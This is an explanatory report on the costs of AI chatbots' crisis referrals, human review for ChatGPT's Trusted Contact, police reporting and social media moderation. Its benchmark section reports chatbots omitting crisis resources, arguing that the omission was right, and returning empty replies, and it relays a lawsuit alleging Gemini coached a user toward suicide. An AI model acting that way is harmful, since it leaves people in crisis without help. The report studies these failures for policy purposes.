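| Kansas's state fund for 988 | $10 million |
| Foundation grants that Cause IQ counted to 419 crisis lines | At least $6 million |

Google is offering $10 million a year worldwide, which is about 4% of what the US government offered to administer one country's network and about as much as Kansas sets aside for its own residents. Divided equally among ThroughLine's 1,600 crisis lines, it would give each $6,250 a year. At the American staffing costs assumed earlier, it would keep about 24 counsellors on duty around the clock, though it would go further in countries with lower wages.

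The grant is substantial, however, compared with other private giving. Cause IQ's *Grants for crisis hotlines*, which draws on American foundations' tax filings, counted 756 grants to 419 crisis lines in one year, with a median of $1,000. Cause IQ warns that this is probably an undercount because it includes only foundations that file electronically. Even so, a $100,000 grant from Google could be the largest private donation many small crisis lines have ever received.

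Google did not disclose how many users see the panel, so it is impossible to tell whether $10 million covers the work that Gemini creates. If Gemini made 1.2 million referrals a week, the figure assumed earlier for ChatGPT, the grant would cover a year of the resulting contacts if 0.8% of referrals led to one and each contact cost $20. At Kansas's cost of $160 per contact, it would cover an uptake of only 0.1%. If Gemini made far fewer referrals, the grant would cover a higher uptake.

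Google's announcement named none of the crisis lines that would receive the money. It did name ReflexAI, a company that makes training software for people who handle difficult conversations. ReflexAI will get $4 million, free help from Google staff, and Google's AI models for its products. The announcement is unclear about whether the $4 million is part of the $30 million. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) counted it as part of the larger commitment. If that is right, at most $26 million remains for crisis lines, or about $8.7 million a year.

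ReflexAI's platform, Prepare, lets staff and volunteers practise on simulated people in distress. Lines for Life, an American crisis service, already trains its responders with AI-simulated callers, including one called Finley who has been passed over for a job and feels suicidal. Trainees can make mistakes without hurting anyone, and can practise at any hour without a colleague to play the caller. This could help crisis lines that lose staff often and train replacements slowly, but it doesn't pay trainees' wages once they are ready to work. It is also unclear whether crisis lines come first, because the two priority partners that Google named, Erika's Lighthouse and Educators Thriving, are education organisations.

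Google says it previously gave significant funding and technical help to The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people, and a grant for HomeTeam, a ReflexAI tool that teaches veterans to support one another.

Other AI companies have put money and effort into measuring how chatbots respond. Anthropic is offering $5 million for benchmarks that test whether a model answers distressed users safely, according to *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026). OpenAI developed its own benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026). This work may lead to better referrals, but it doesn't pay for anyone to answer them.

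### How often chatbots refer people in crisis

Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. The research came from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. The full results are more informative than the headline and less alarming about referral.

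*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. An AI drafted a checklist for each conversation, with about ten items on average, and clinicians revised it and weighted the items by importance. An item might require the model to recognise the danger, calm the user or name a particular crisis service. Three AI judges marked each final reply against the checklist. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed slightly more with individual clinicians than the clinicians did with one another.

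The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks and the best 88.4%. Models rarely did anything harmful, and the median score on avoiding harm was 94.5%. They did less well when they had to act, with median scores of 70.3% on practical resources and only 46% on calming the situation down. They were no better at helping users who were planning or acting on suicidal thoughts than at helping users at an earlier stage.

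TIME's summary is based on a narrower measure. Rein and colleagues found that in the 36,337 conversations where a model met every item on recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item on resources in 12,824, or 35.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.9% to 69.6%.

When the researchers examined 200 of the conversations that failed for missing an item, 94.5% contained some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. These figures contradict Voss (2026), who reported in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that the models did not direct these users to a hotline. Usually the model had given a general answer where the clinicians wanted a specific one. If the sample is representative, models that recognised a crisis offered no route to a human in about 2% of conversations, and did not name a crisis line or emergency service in about 8%.

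Even those figures may be too high for the consumer apps. Rein and colleagues tested the underlying models without the banners that companies add, and a ChatGPT or Claude user may see a crisis line in a banner even when the reply doesn't mention one. Transluce compared the apps with the underlying models and found that, apart from these banners, the apps were not generally safer. But nearly all the test conversations were short, with three user messages at most, and they assumed that the user was in the United States. We can't tell from them what happens after several hours of conversation, or whether a user in Lagos gets a number that works.

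The top-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, is from Meta, which bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. This commercial connection could raise doubts about the ranking, but the lowest-scoring model, Llama 4 Maverick, is also from Meta, and a panel of entirely different AI judges produced almost the same ranking. Length is a more serious concern. Muse Spark wrote the longest replies, and a rough adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. A longer reply can cover more of a checklist, but a person in crisis may not read 700 words.

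Most of the misses seem to come from how the models were trained rather than from a lack of ability. When the researchers showed models a reply that met an item they had missed, the models usually recognized that it did but still preferred their own. In 39% of the cases about resources, the model explicitly argued that it was right to leave the resource out. That may sometimes have been true, since one of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was tired of hearing about helplines. Deployers who want more referrals can probably get them by changing how they train their models.

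### Why better referral costs the referrer so little

Suppose 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week each have one conversation that needs a referral, and 8% of them currently get no crisis line's number. If OpenAI closed that gap, ChatGPT would make 96,000 more referrals a week. If 5% of those referrals led to a contact, crisis lines would receive about 250,000 more contacts a year, which would cost about $5 million at $20 each or $40 million at $160. The cost would be lower wherever a banner already shows the number. OpenAI would pay for a round of training and could then report a better score.

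Referrals also have value for the company when nobody calls. In March 2026 the family of a 36-year-old Florida man sued Google over his death, alleging that Gemini had coached him towards suicide. According to Tolomia, Google responded that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources several times. Whatever the court decides, a record of referrals is useful to a defendant, and that record is the same whether or not a counsellor was available to answer.

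The same costs affect how companies treat false alarms. Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. This is a sensible policy for a banner, and it's easy to adopt when the company doesn't employ the people who answer. A deployer that paid $20 for every contact would check more carefully who sees the banner.

Having crisis lines bill deployers for each contact would not necessarily be an improvement, because companies would save money by building chatbots that discouraged people from calling, and some would be tempted to do so. At present, deployers have no financial reason to withhold a phone number from someone who needs it. Any scheme to make companies contribute should avoid creating such a reason, for instance by basing payments on the number of users rather than referrals.

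### What crisis lines want to know, and what they ask for

Kelly Zuromski, a researcher at Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that supports people by text, is unsure who follows through on a chatbot's referral and whether the handoff works, according to Voss. OpenAI and Google could help to measure follow-through by publishing how many users see a crisis panel and how many press a button. A crisis line could then compare those figures with the number of contacts that reached a counsellor.

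Crisis Text Line seeks money from companies as it would from other donors. Its *Partnerships Hub* invites them to choose a giving level and promises to make generosity "on-brand", with options that include limited-edition products and social media campaigns. This suits a clothing company that wants to support a cause. But if an AI company's product also sends people to the service, its donation may do no more than cover the cost of the work it has created. A crisis line that asks for a gift has little leverage, because it can't easily refuse the referrals. Its number is public, and most crisis lines wouldn't want to turn callers away to make a point about funding.

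### What companies can do quickly, and what they can stop

The companies have a reasonable case for referral. ThroughLine can have its web page or panel running in a customer's product within 48 hours, while a law or treaty covering 180 countries would take years and might never come. Referral also leaves the user in control and keeps crisis care with trained people, whom Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all tell users a chatbot cannot replace. Anthropic has also asked the International Association for Suicide Prevention to bring together clinicians, researchers and people who have lived through suicidal crises to advise it. In late 2025, it reported that its newest model responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations, up from 56% for an earlier one.

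Taylor also supports referral because the alternative may be silence. If an AI ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, he told reporters, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still be without support. Even a referral to a busy helpline is far better than an empty reply, which one model in DistressBench returned in 7.5% of all conversations and in 34.2% of those in which the user's agitation was escalating.

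Crisis lines can't plan around voluntary arrangements. ThroughLine's customers can cancel at any time. Google chose the size of its grant, will choose who receives it and has committed to only three years, although the one-touch panel may keep sending people to crisis lines long after that. A crisis line that uses the money to open a night shift will have to find another funder around 2029 or close the shift after people have come to rely on it. A cautious director would spend the grant on things that outlast it, such as a better phone system or a training course, but the night shift would still depend on its current funders.

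## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: human reviewers paid by the company

When a chatbot refers a user to a crisis line, another organisation pays the counsellor. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have also been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert in a crisis. OpenAI pays people to review the situation before it alerts the friend or relative, who is unpaid.

### How an alert reaches a friend

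OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how users set up the feature. In the settings, the user chooses one adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if that person accepts within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.

From then on, software looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When it finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact directly. "A small team of specially trained people" then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or app. The message gives only the general reason, without the transcript, and encourages the contact to check in.

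According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers see a conversation for this purpose only after ChatGPT has warned the user. The warning is fair, but it also gives people time to back out. Users can remove their contact at any time, and someone who doesn't want her sister to know may do so immediately. The help page describes the trigger as talk of suicide, whereas the May announcement referred to self-harm. A narrower trigger would give reviewers fewer conversations to read, though OpenAI may only have changed the wording.

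### Finding the feature

Trusted Contact is of little use to people who don't know about it before a crisis. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it. A colleague who was new to ChatGPT then opened an account, and nothing in the sign-up process mentioned the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. She was using voice mode, where Trusted Contact doesn't work, which may explain that answer.

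An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is late, because the friend still has to accept the invitation, and a user who enrols at midnight may have no working contact until the next day or week. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

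The spokesperson also described "good adoption" but gave no number. OpenAI's announcement and help pages contain no figures for enrolment, alerts or staff either, so outsiders can only estimate what the reviewers cost.

### What it would cost to review everyone

Suppose that OpenAI extended this kind of review to every user. The number of conversations for reviewers to read would be:

flags a week = users at risk × share caught + other users × share wrongly flagged

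If 0.15% of 800 million weekly users are at risk, that is 1.2 million people. If the software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would produce about 9.1 million flags a week, of which about 8 million would be false alarms and only 1.14 million, or one in eight, would be correct. At 10 minutes each, reading them would take 1.5 million hours a week, or the work of about 43,000 people at 35 hours each.

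The next table compares this with software that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other users. Both cost estimates use $40 per working hour including overheads, the rate assumed earlier for crisis counsellors.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags a week | 1.14 million | 1.14 million |
| False alarms a week | 8.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 59% |
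| Reviewers needed | 43,000 | 9,200 |
| Cost a year | $3.2 billion | $670 million |
| Cost for each correct flag | $53 | $11 |

The user count and the 0.15% match what OpenAI reported in October 2025, but the error rates, the 10 minutes and the hourly cost are illustrative assumptions. At $15 an hour, the larger bill would be $1.2 billion. At $40 an hour, with the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in autumn 2026 and everything else unchanged, it would be about $4.7 billion.

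The earlier estimate of 3,300 reviewers was much lower because it allowed five minutes per conversation and left out false alarms, which account for seven-eighths of the work in the first column. Raising the share of safe users correctly left alone from 99% to 99.9% would cut about 34,000 jobs and $2.5 billion a year. A company that had to review everyone the software flags would therefore spend heavily on better detection. It could also save money by making the software less sensitive, but that would miss more people. At the assumed 95% sensitivity, the software already misses 60,000 people at risk every week.

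Even the cheaper version would cost about 50% more than the roughly $437 million a year that the US government spends on 988, although it would cover the whole world. That money would pay only for deciding whether to send a message, not for anyone to talk with the person in distress.

Review has one financial advantage over a crisis line because flagged conversations stay in the queue, while callers hang up. If 115 flags arrive each hour and take an average of 10 minutes each, they keep about 19 reviewers busy. With 20 on duty, the queueing formula used for 988 gives an average wait of about 10 minutes, well within OpenAI's one-hour target. The reviewers are busy 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the counsellors in the crisis-line example. The target matters because an hour's delay costs OpenAI little but may be very long for the user.

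### How voluntary enrolment shrinks the bill

OpenAI reviews conversations for Trusted Contact only when the user has enrolled and the contact has accepted. If these users resemble everyone else, the cost of review falls in proportion to their share of all users.

| Share of users enrolled | Reviewers and yearly cost, 1% wrongly flagged | Reviewers and yearly cost, 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
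| 100% | 43,000; $3.2 billion | 9,200; $670 million |
| 10% | 4,300; $320 million | 920; $67 million |
| 1% | 430; $32 million | 92; $6.7 million |
| 0.1% | 43; $3.2 million | 9; $0.7 million |

The bottom row understates the cost a little, because keeping even one reviewer on duty day and night takes about five employees, and OpenAI needs reviewers who can read many languages. Still, "a small team" is consistent with low enrolment or very accurate software. On the same assumptions, a team of 50 could review 10,500 flags a week, enough for about 900,000 enrolled users with the worse software or about 4.3 million with the better software.

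Each additional enrolled user costs OpenAI about $4 a year in the first case and 84 cents in the second, so the company saves a little money whenever a user fails to find the settings page. Nothing in NPR's reporting suggests that OpenAI hid the feature to save on reviewers. But a company that wanted more people to enrol could easily ask for a trusted contact at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery does for an emergency contact.

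People who enrol probably differ from other users, since someone who has been suicidal before has more reason to enrol. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the non-profit Now Matters Now, told NPR that members of her peer support groups had asked for a similar feature so they could choose a person in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

If 1% of users enrol and they are ten times as likely as others to be at risk, the worse software would produce about 193,000 flags a week. Of these, 59% would be correct instead of 12%, because the same number of people would include more real cases. OpenAI would need about 920 reviewers rather than 430 and would pay $67 million a year, but each correct flag would cost $11, the same as with much better software. Inviting people at higher risk to enrol can therefore improve accuracy as much as making the detector ten times better.

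### What the friend is asked to do

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells friends and relatives that they are not expected to act as counsellors or crisis responders, but its instructions are demanding. The contact should find a private moment to talk, listen without rushing to solve anything, and ask directly about suicide. If the answer is yes, the contact should stay, find out how urgent the danger is, and offer to contact a crisis line or a professional together. The conversation should end with a plan for the next one. If the person doesn't respond, the contact should try to reach them another way and consider asking someone else to check on them.

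This is good advice, and following it takes several hours of work. Crisis counsellors do similar work, but they have training, a supervisor nearby and a shift that ends. The friend has a web page open, may be in another city, and doesn't know what the user wrote. The friend can't tell from the message whether the user had a passing thought or has a plan for tonight, so a sensible friend has to assume the worst until the user answers.

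If 1% of users enrolled, with the ordinary level of risk, and each correct flag led to one alert, reviewers would send 11,400 alerts a week. If each alert took a friend three hours, friends would spend about 34,000 hours a week on them. Reviewers would spend 15,000 hours a week with the worse software and only about 3,200 with the better one. At an assumed $20 an hour, the friends' time would be worth $36 million a year, slightly more than the larger of the two review bills. Better software would save OpenAI money, but friends would still spend just as long on each alert.

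The reviewers' mistakes also affect friends. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in 20 of the false alarms from the worse software, about 4,000 more friends a week would receive a frightening message about someone who was not at serious risk, and roughly one alert in four would be wrong. OpenAI warns contacts that an alert may not reflect what the person is feeling. People may still welcome a call prompted by a false alert, but a friend who received several false alerts would learn to ignore the next one.

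OpenAI doesn't pay for the care that follows either, only for the ten minutes of review that led to it. If the friend and the user ring 988 together, the call costs the crisis line as much as any other. The friend may also ring alone, since OpenAI suggests that contacts turn to crisis lines for guidance. If the friend calls an ambulance, OpenAI doesn't pay for that. All of these calls may be warranted.

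### Consent, and the people it leaves out

There are good reasons to make the feature voluntary. Users decide who will know, which matters a great deal to someone whose family is part of the problem, and the friend they choose has agreed to be contacted. OpenAI also needs users to name someone, because it can't alert a relative whose name and address it doesn't have. Keeping the transcript private should make users more willing to write honestly. If they thought that every dark remark might reach a stranger and then their family, many would stop making such remarks to ChatGPT, and the software would be less likely to detect their distress.

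But the feature depends on the user having someone to name. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. She doubted that a chatbot could help them get past this belief, and said a trained clinician can help a patient work out whom to choose. Some of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to AI because they feared being a burden. Lockman still saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

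The number of people Trusted Contact misses depends mostly on who enrols. If 1% of users enrol and their risk is average, it covers 12,000 of the 1.2 million people at risk each week. If they are ten times more likely than average to be at risk, it covers 120,000. The rest include people who don't know about the feature, people who talk to ChatGPT by voice, people whose chosen friend never answered the invitation, and people who use a work or university account, where Trusted Contact isn't available.

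Compulsory review with an alert to a relative would cover more users, but it would cost the amount shown in the first table and greatly reduce privacy. Asking every new user to name a contact, while letting them refuse, would preserve most of that privacy and could greatly increase enrolment. It would still do little for people who have nobody to name. A crisis line remains the better option for them because they can use it without a contact.

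### Alerts to parents

Teenagers can't choose their contact in this way. If a parent has linked accounts with them, the alert goes to that parent, even if the teenager would rather talk to an aunt or a teacher. Linking is also voluntary. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers whose parents haven't linked accounts get the teen version's other protections but no parental alerts.

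The Youth AI Safety Institute inferred from its disputed tests of parental alerts that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. If the institute is right, the reason may be to limit false alarms. A teenager who has written about self-harm for three weeks is more likely to be at risk than one who has mentioned it once. Waiting for a history would therefore spare reviewers and parents many false alarms, but it would also mean that a teenager's first crisis triggers no alert.

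Parents may not be able to rely on the chatbot to fill that gap. After the teen version launched in August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made in the institute's tests. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester wrote that they were 13, so a child who lies about their age at sign-up could fall outside the parental system.

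OpenAI now also alerts parents with linked accounts when it shuts down their child's account over violent threats or acts of violence, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*. In a July 2026 note in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish edition of its page on parental controls, OpenAI explains that the alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger.

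When OpenAI sends such an alert, it closes the account and leaves the parent to find out whether the child meant it, look for professional help and decide whether to tell the school or the police. Parents don't have access to the conversations either, so a parent who wasn't aware of any problem that morning must make these decisions with less information than the reviewer had.

### Reports to police

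OpenAI may report users to the police if they seem dangerous to other people. Its earlier policy allowed reviewers to report anyone they judged to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. In February 2026, a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, was one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter, which OpenAI denies. The province has also sued, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

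In an April post, OpenAI described a more flexible test. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user need not have stated the target, means and timing. The post does not mention Tumbler Ridge, so only the timing connects the new test to it. OpenAI pays for trained staff to review the flags and for deeper investigation of more serious cases.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. The published figures therefore do not show how much reporting increased after the shooting or how many reports were false alarms. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited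 children in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4,900 a week.

One report from an AI company can create work for several public agencies. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police arrested him, and he spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the report may have saved the boy's life, and the public expense was clearly justified. If it is false, the public paid to detain an innocent man for nearly two months.

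At the present rate, the burden is small. If each of 800 reports a year took an assumed 100 hours of police and court time, they would occupy about 44 full-time workers worldwide. The number of reports could grow because OpenAI's incentives have changed. If it fails to make a report, it may face a lawsuit and terrible publicity, while most of the burden of a mistaken report falls on the police and the user. A cautious company will therefore report more doubtful cases. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for early 2027 could show whether OpenAI is doing this, but Rijo found no commitment to publish error rates or referrals by country.

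The reasons OpenAI says it may call the police do not include a user's danger to themselves. Sending two officers for an hour to each of the 1.14 million people correctly flagged in the first example would take about 65,000 full-time officers, and many users would be frightened to find police at the door. So when a suicidal adult has a trusted contact, that friend is left to decide whether to call emergency services without having seen the conversation.

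## Content moderation and school monitoring: what human review costs

Social media and school monitoring companies were paying people to read flagged messages long before OpenAI did. Social media moderators judge posts that software or other users have reported, and many American schools pay a monitoring company to check what pupils write on school accounts. The two industries' staffing, prices and mistakes give some idea of what human review would cost a chatbot company and what burdens the company would pass on to others.

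### Moderators per million users

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report regularly how many people moderate their content. Social Media Today reported that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for 189 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that Meta had about 5,900 for Facebook's 264 million users and Instagram's 297 million. Many people use both of Meta's apps, so its combined number of users is between 297 million and 561 million.

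| Company | EU moderators, first half of 2026 | Moderators per million monthly users | Earlier number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3,738 | 20 | 6,354 (first half of 2024) |
| Meta | About 5,900 | 11 to 20 | About 7,700 (reported in March 2026) |

At 20 moderators per million users, a service with 800 million users would employ about 16,000. That is within the range of 9,200 to 43,000 reviewers estimated earlier for checking every ChatGPT user, so with reasonably accurate software, reviewing everyone would require a workforce of a size already normal for social media companies.

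Staffing in smaller languages is thinner than the averages suggest. Meta (2025) listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages in the first half of 2025, but two-thirds worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and Meta says those teams cover the whole world. German had 635 reviewers, or about 19 per million Facebook users in Germany, and Polish had 135, or fewer than six per million in Poland. Estonian had three reviewers, Maltese one and Irish none. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that TikTok had no dedicated Maltese moderators in early 2024.

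Meta partly makes up for this with about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who handle material that needs no translation, such as nudity. A chatbot company can't do the same with a conversation about suicide. A team of three, like Meta's Estonian reviewers, could not cover every hour of the week. The company would have to hire more people than the workload justifies, rely on machine translation, or leave some users waiting until morning.

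### What moderators earn, and what the work does to them

In 2019 Facebook set minimum pay for its American contract moderators at $22 an hour in San Francisco, New York and Washington, and $18 in cheaper cities such as Phoenix. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites these rates among its sources and bases its own estimates on an assumed $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. Some moderators earn much more. Of the 19 US moderators in *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of the mental health toll of moderation, 58% earned at least $90,000 a year. But 42% of the 19 worked directly for a major technology company, and the sample is too small to establish a typical wage.

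Outsourcing abroad can cut the cost by more than 90%. TIME reported in 2022 that some of Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, who worked for a contractor called Sama, took home about $1.50 an hour. The $40 an hour assumed earlier for ChatGPT's reviewers, which includes overheads, is therefore closer to the cost of a well-run American team than to that of the cheapest arrangement the industry has used.

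Companies have kept moderation cheap through low pay and by leaving others to cover some of its costs. Moderators in the American sample spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and nearly nine in ten had handled material showing child abuse. If a moderator becomes ill from this work and leaves, her family and health insurer may bear most of the cost.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former workers. Each was due at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing but promised better access to counselling. If the average worker had spent one year in the job and worked 1,900 hours, the settlement would come to about $2.40 per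 hour of moderation. That would add 13% to an $18 hourly wage, which a large company can easily afford.

Later cases have tested whether Meta is responsible for workers whom a contractor hired abroad. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 of his colleagues filed a separate case in 2023 after losing their jobs. A Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them, according to reports filed with the court in December 2024. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. A Barcelona court ruled the same year that a moderator's mental illness was a work injury.

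Meta now says that its contracts with outsourcing firms require psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a service available at all hours. The price of moderation therefore includes some of the cost of prevention. The cost of long-term illness is harder to include because symptoms may continue after the job and the contract end.

### Replacing moderators with software

TikTok's EU moderation staff has shrunk by 41% since the first half of 2024, although it grew by 64 people in the latest half-year. Meta's fell by nearly a quarter between its last two reports. Both companies rely heavily on software for moderation. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Meta has outlined plans to replace moderators with AI.

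Moderation software may work badly without human reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful ones were still up on Twitter, now called X. The researchers also tested AI systems, and none could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless or merely rude ones. OpenAI has since replaced one of those systems, GPT-5.1, with stronger models, so the newest software may do better.

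The software was much better at ranking tweets. In a typical language, half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% it scored as most suspicious. A company can therefore have moderators start at the top of the list and read as far down as its budget allows. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, and found that those moderators would prevent only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of that exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or roughly $66 million based on its 2021 accounts.

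This matters for chatbots because hate was about as rare on Twitter as signs of suicidal planning are on ChatGPT (0.29% of tweets, against 0.15% of weekly users). Companies could still use detection software that is too unreliable to act alone to rank conversations for human review. The number of users in danger whom reviewers reached would then depend largely on how many reviewers the company paid. But a reviewer can read a tweet in seconds, while a long conversation may take ten minutes, so going equally far down the list would cost much more.

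### Germany's deadline for removing illegal posts

Governments can try to influence that choice by law. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came into force in October 2017, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and generally to decide less obvious cases within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million. The law set no minimum number of moderators, but companies that received more than 100 complaints a year had to describe their staff in public reports every six months.

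Facebook's German workforce grew quickly around that time. By January 2016, its contractor Arvato had hired at least 100 people to monitor hate speech, according to Fortune (2016). The Associated Press reported in November 2017 that Facebook was adding 500 contractors in Essen, which would bring the total in Germany to more than 1,200 by the end of the year. *Social networks publish their second transparency reports* (Raab, 2019) states that about 2,000 people were checking posts in Essen and Berlin by late 2018.

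The law probably explains part of this growth. Facebook's Berlin centre was older than the law, but its work became more urgent afterwards, according to The Independent. Facebook was also hiring moderators in other countries, and had about 15,000 worldwide by early 2019. Even so, more than one in eight of them worked in Germany, which had a far smaller share of Facebook's users. Some of the moderators in Germany may have reviewed posts from other countries, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the law had an effect.

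The law had a much less consistent effect on the staff who handled formal complaints made under it. The next table uses the companies' reports for the second half of 2018.

| Company | Complaints | Staff handling them | Complaints per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 500 | 63 | 8 |
| YouTube | 250,957 | 75 | 3,300 |
| Twitter | 256,462 | Just over 50 | About 5,000 |

A worker at Twitter would have had about 40 complaints to decide on each working day, while a specialist at Facebook, who also did other work, had eight in six months. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that Facebook received so few complaints largely because it had made complaining difficult. YouTube and Twitter put the legal complaint form in the menu people already used to report posts. Facebook put it on a separate page beside its company information and warned users that a false statement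 could be a crime.

A similar deadline for chatbots would be even easier to avoid. The German time limit began when somebody complained, but in a private conversation with a chatbot there is usually nobody else to complain, so the limit would have to begin when the company's own software flagged the user. A company that struggled to review every flag within an hour could then meet the deadline by making its software less sensitive, and nobody outside the company would see which users it had stopped flagging.

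The evidence on whether moderation in Germany improved is mixed. *Fighting Hate Speech and Terrorist Propaganda on Social Media in Germany* describes a test from before the law, in which an organisation reported 200 items to each company. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. A later study from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found that the law had not significantly changed how Google and Twitter behaved, and that they rejected almost four-fifths of complaints. A high rejection rate doesn't show that the decisions were wrong, because users can complain about lawful posts. Heldt concluded that the companies' reports were too vague to show whether moderation had improved. Moderators checked posts against the company's own rules first, so the reports don't show how many of the posts removed under those rules were also illegal.

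Posts became less hateful after the law took effect. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines more than 800,000 German tweets about refugees from 2016 to 2019. It compares users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with other users, and finds that toxicity in the first group fell by about 19% relative to the average. It also compares Germany with a weighted mix of other countries and estimates that the law prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year. The effect on refugees' safety is the strongest argument for the law, because this benefit would not appear in a platform's accounts.

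That improvement may have faded, or it may have come more from users' caution than from better moderation. Tonneau and colleagues found that by 2022 Twitter was no more likely to remove hateful tweets in German than in languages not covered by such a law. They suggest the problem was enforcement, because the authorities had fined companies for poor reporting and missing procedures rather than for leaving illegal posts online. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in German would have cost Twitter about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine, but the company had little reason to spend that if it didn't expect to be fined.

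NetzDG has since largely given way to the Digital Services Act. Meta had 635 German-language reviewers in 2025, far fewer than the 2,000 people who worked in its German offices in 2018, though the 2025 figure is by language and the 2018 figure is by location. Facebook later restored 18.5% of the German posts and other items that its software acted against in the first half of 2025, compared with 10.7% in English. These rates are only a rough measure of accuracy, because some restorations don't reflect mistakes and some mistakes are never reversed, but they suggest that years of regulation had not made the software unusually accurate for German users.

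### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook has also used software and reviewers to look for users in danger. It began testing this in the United States in March 2017 and extended it that November to most other countries, but not to the European Union, which has stricter privacy rules. The software examines posts, live videos and friends' comments such as "Are you ok?", and moves the most worrying cases to the front of the reviewers' queue. A trained reviewer can then have Facebook show the user sources of help or, if the danger seems immediate, contact local emergency services.

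In November 2017 Facebook said it had worked with emergency services on more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped them reach about 3,500 people in a year. That is fewer than ten a day on a service with more than two billion users. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week with signs of suicidal planning is about 18,000 times Facebook's weekly rate. Much of the gap must come from the threshold, since Facebook counted only the cases it passed to emergency services, though people also write differently in a private chat than in front of their friends.

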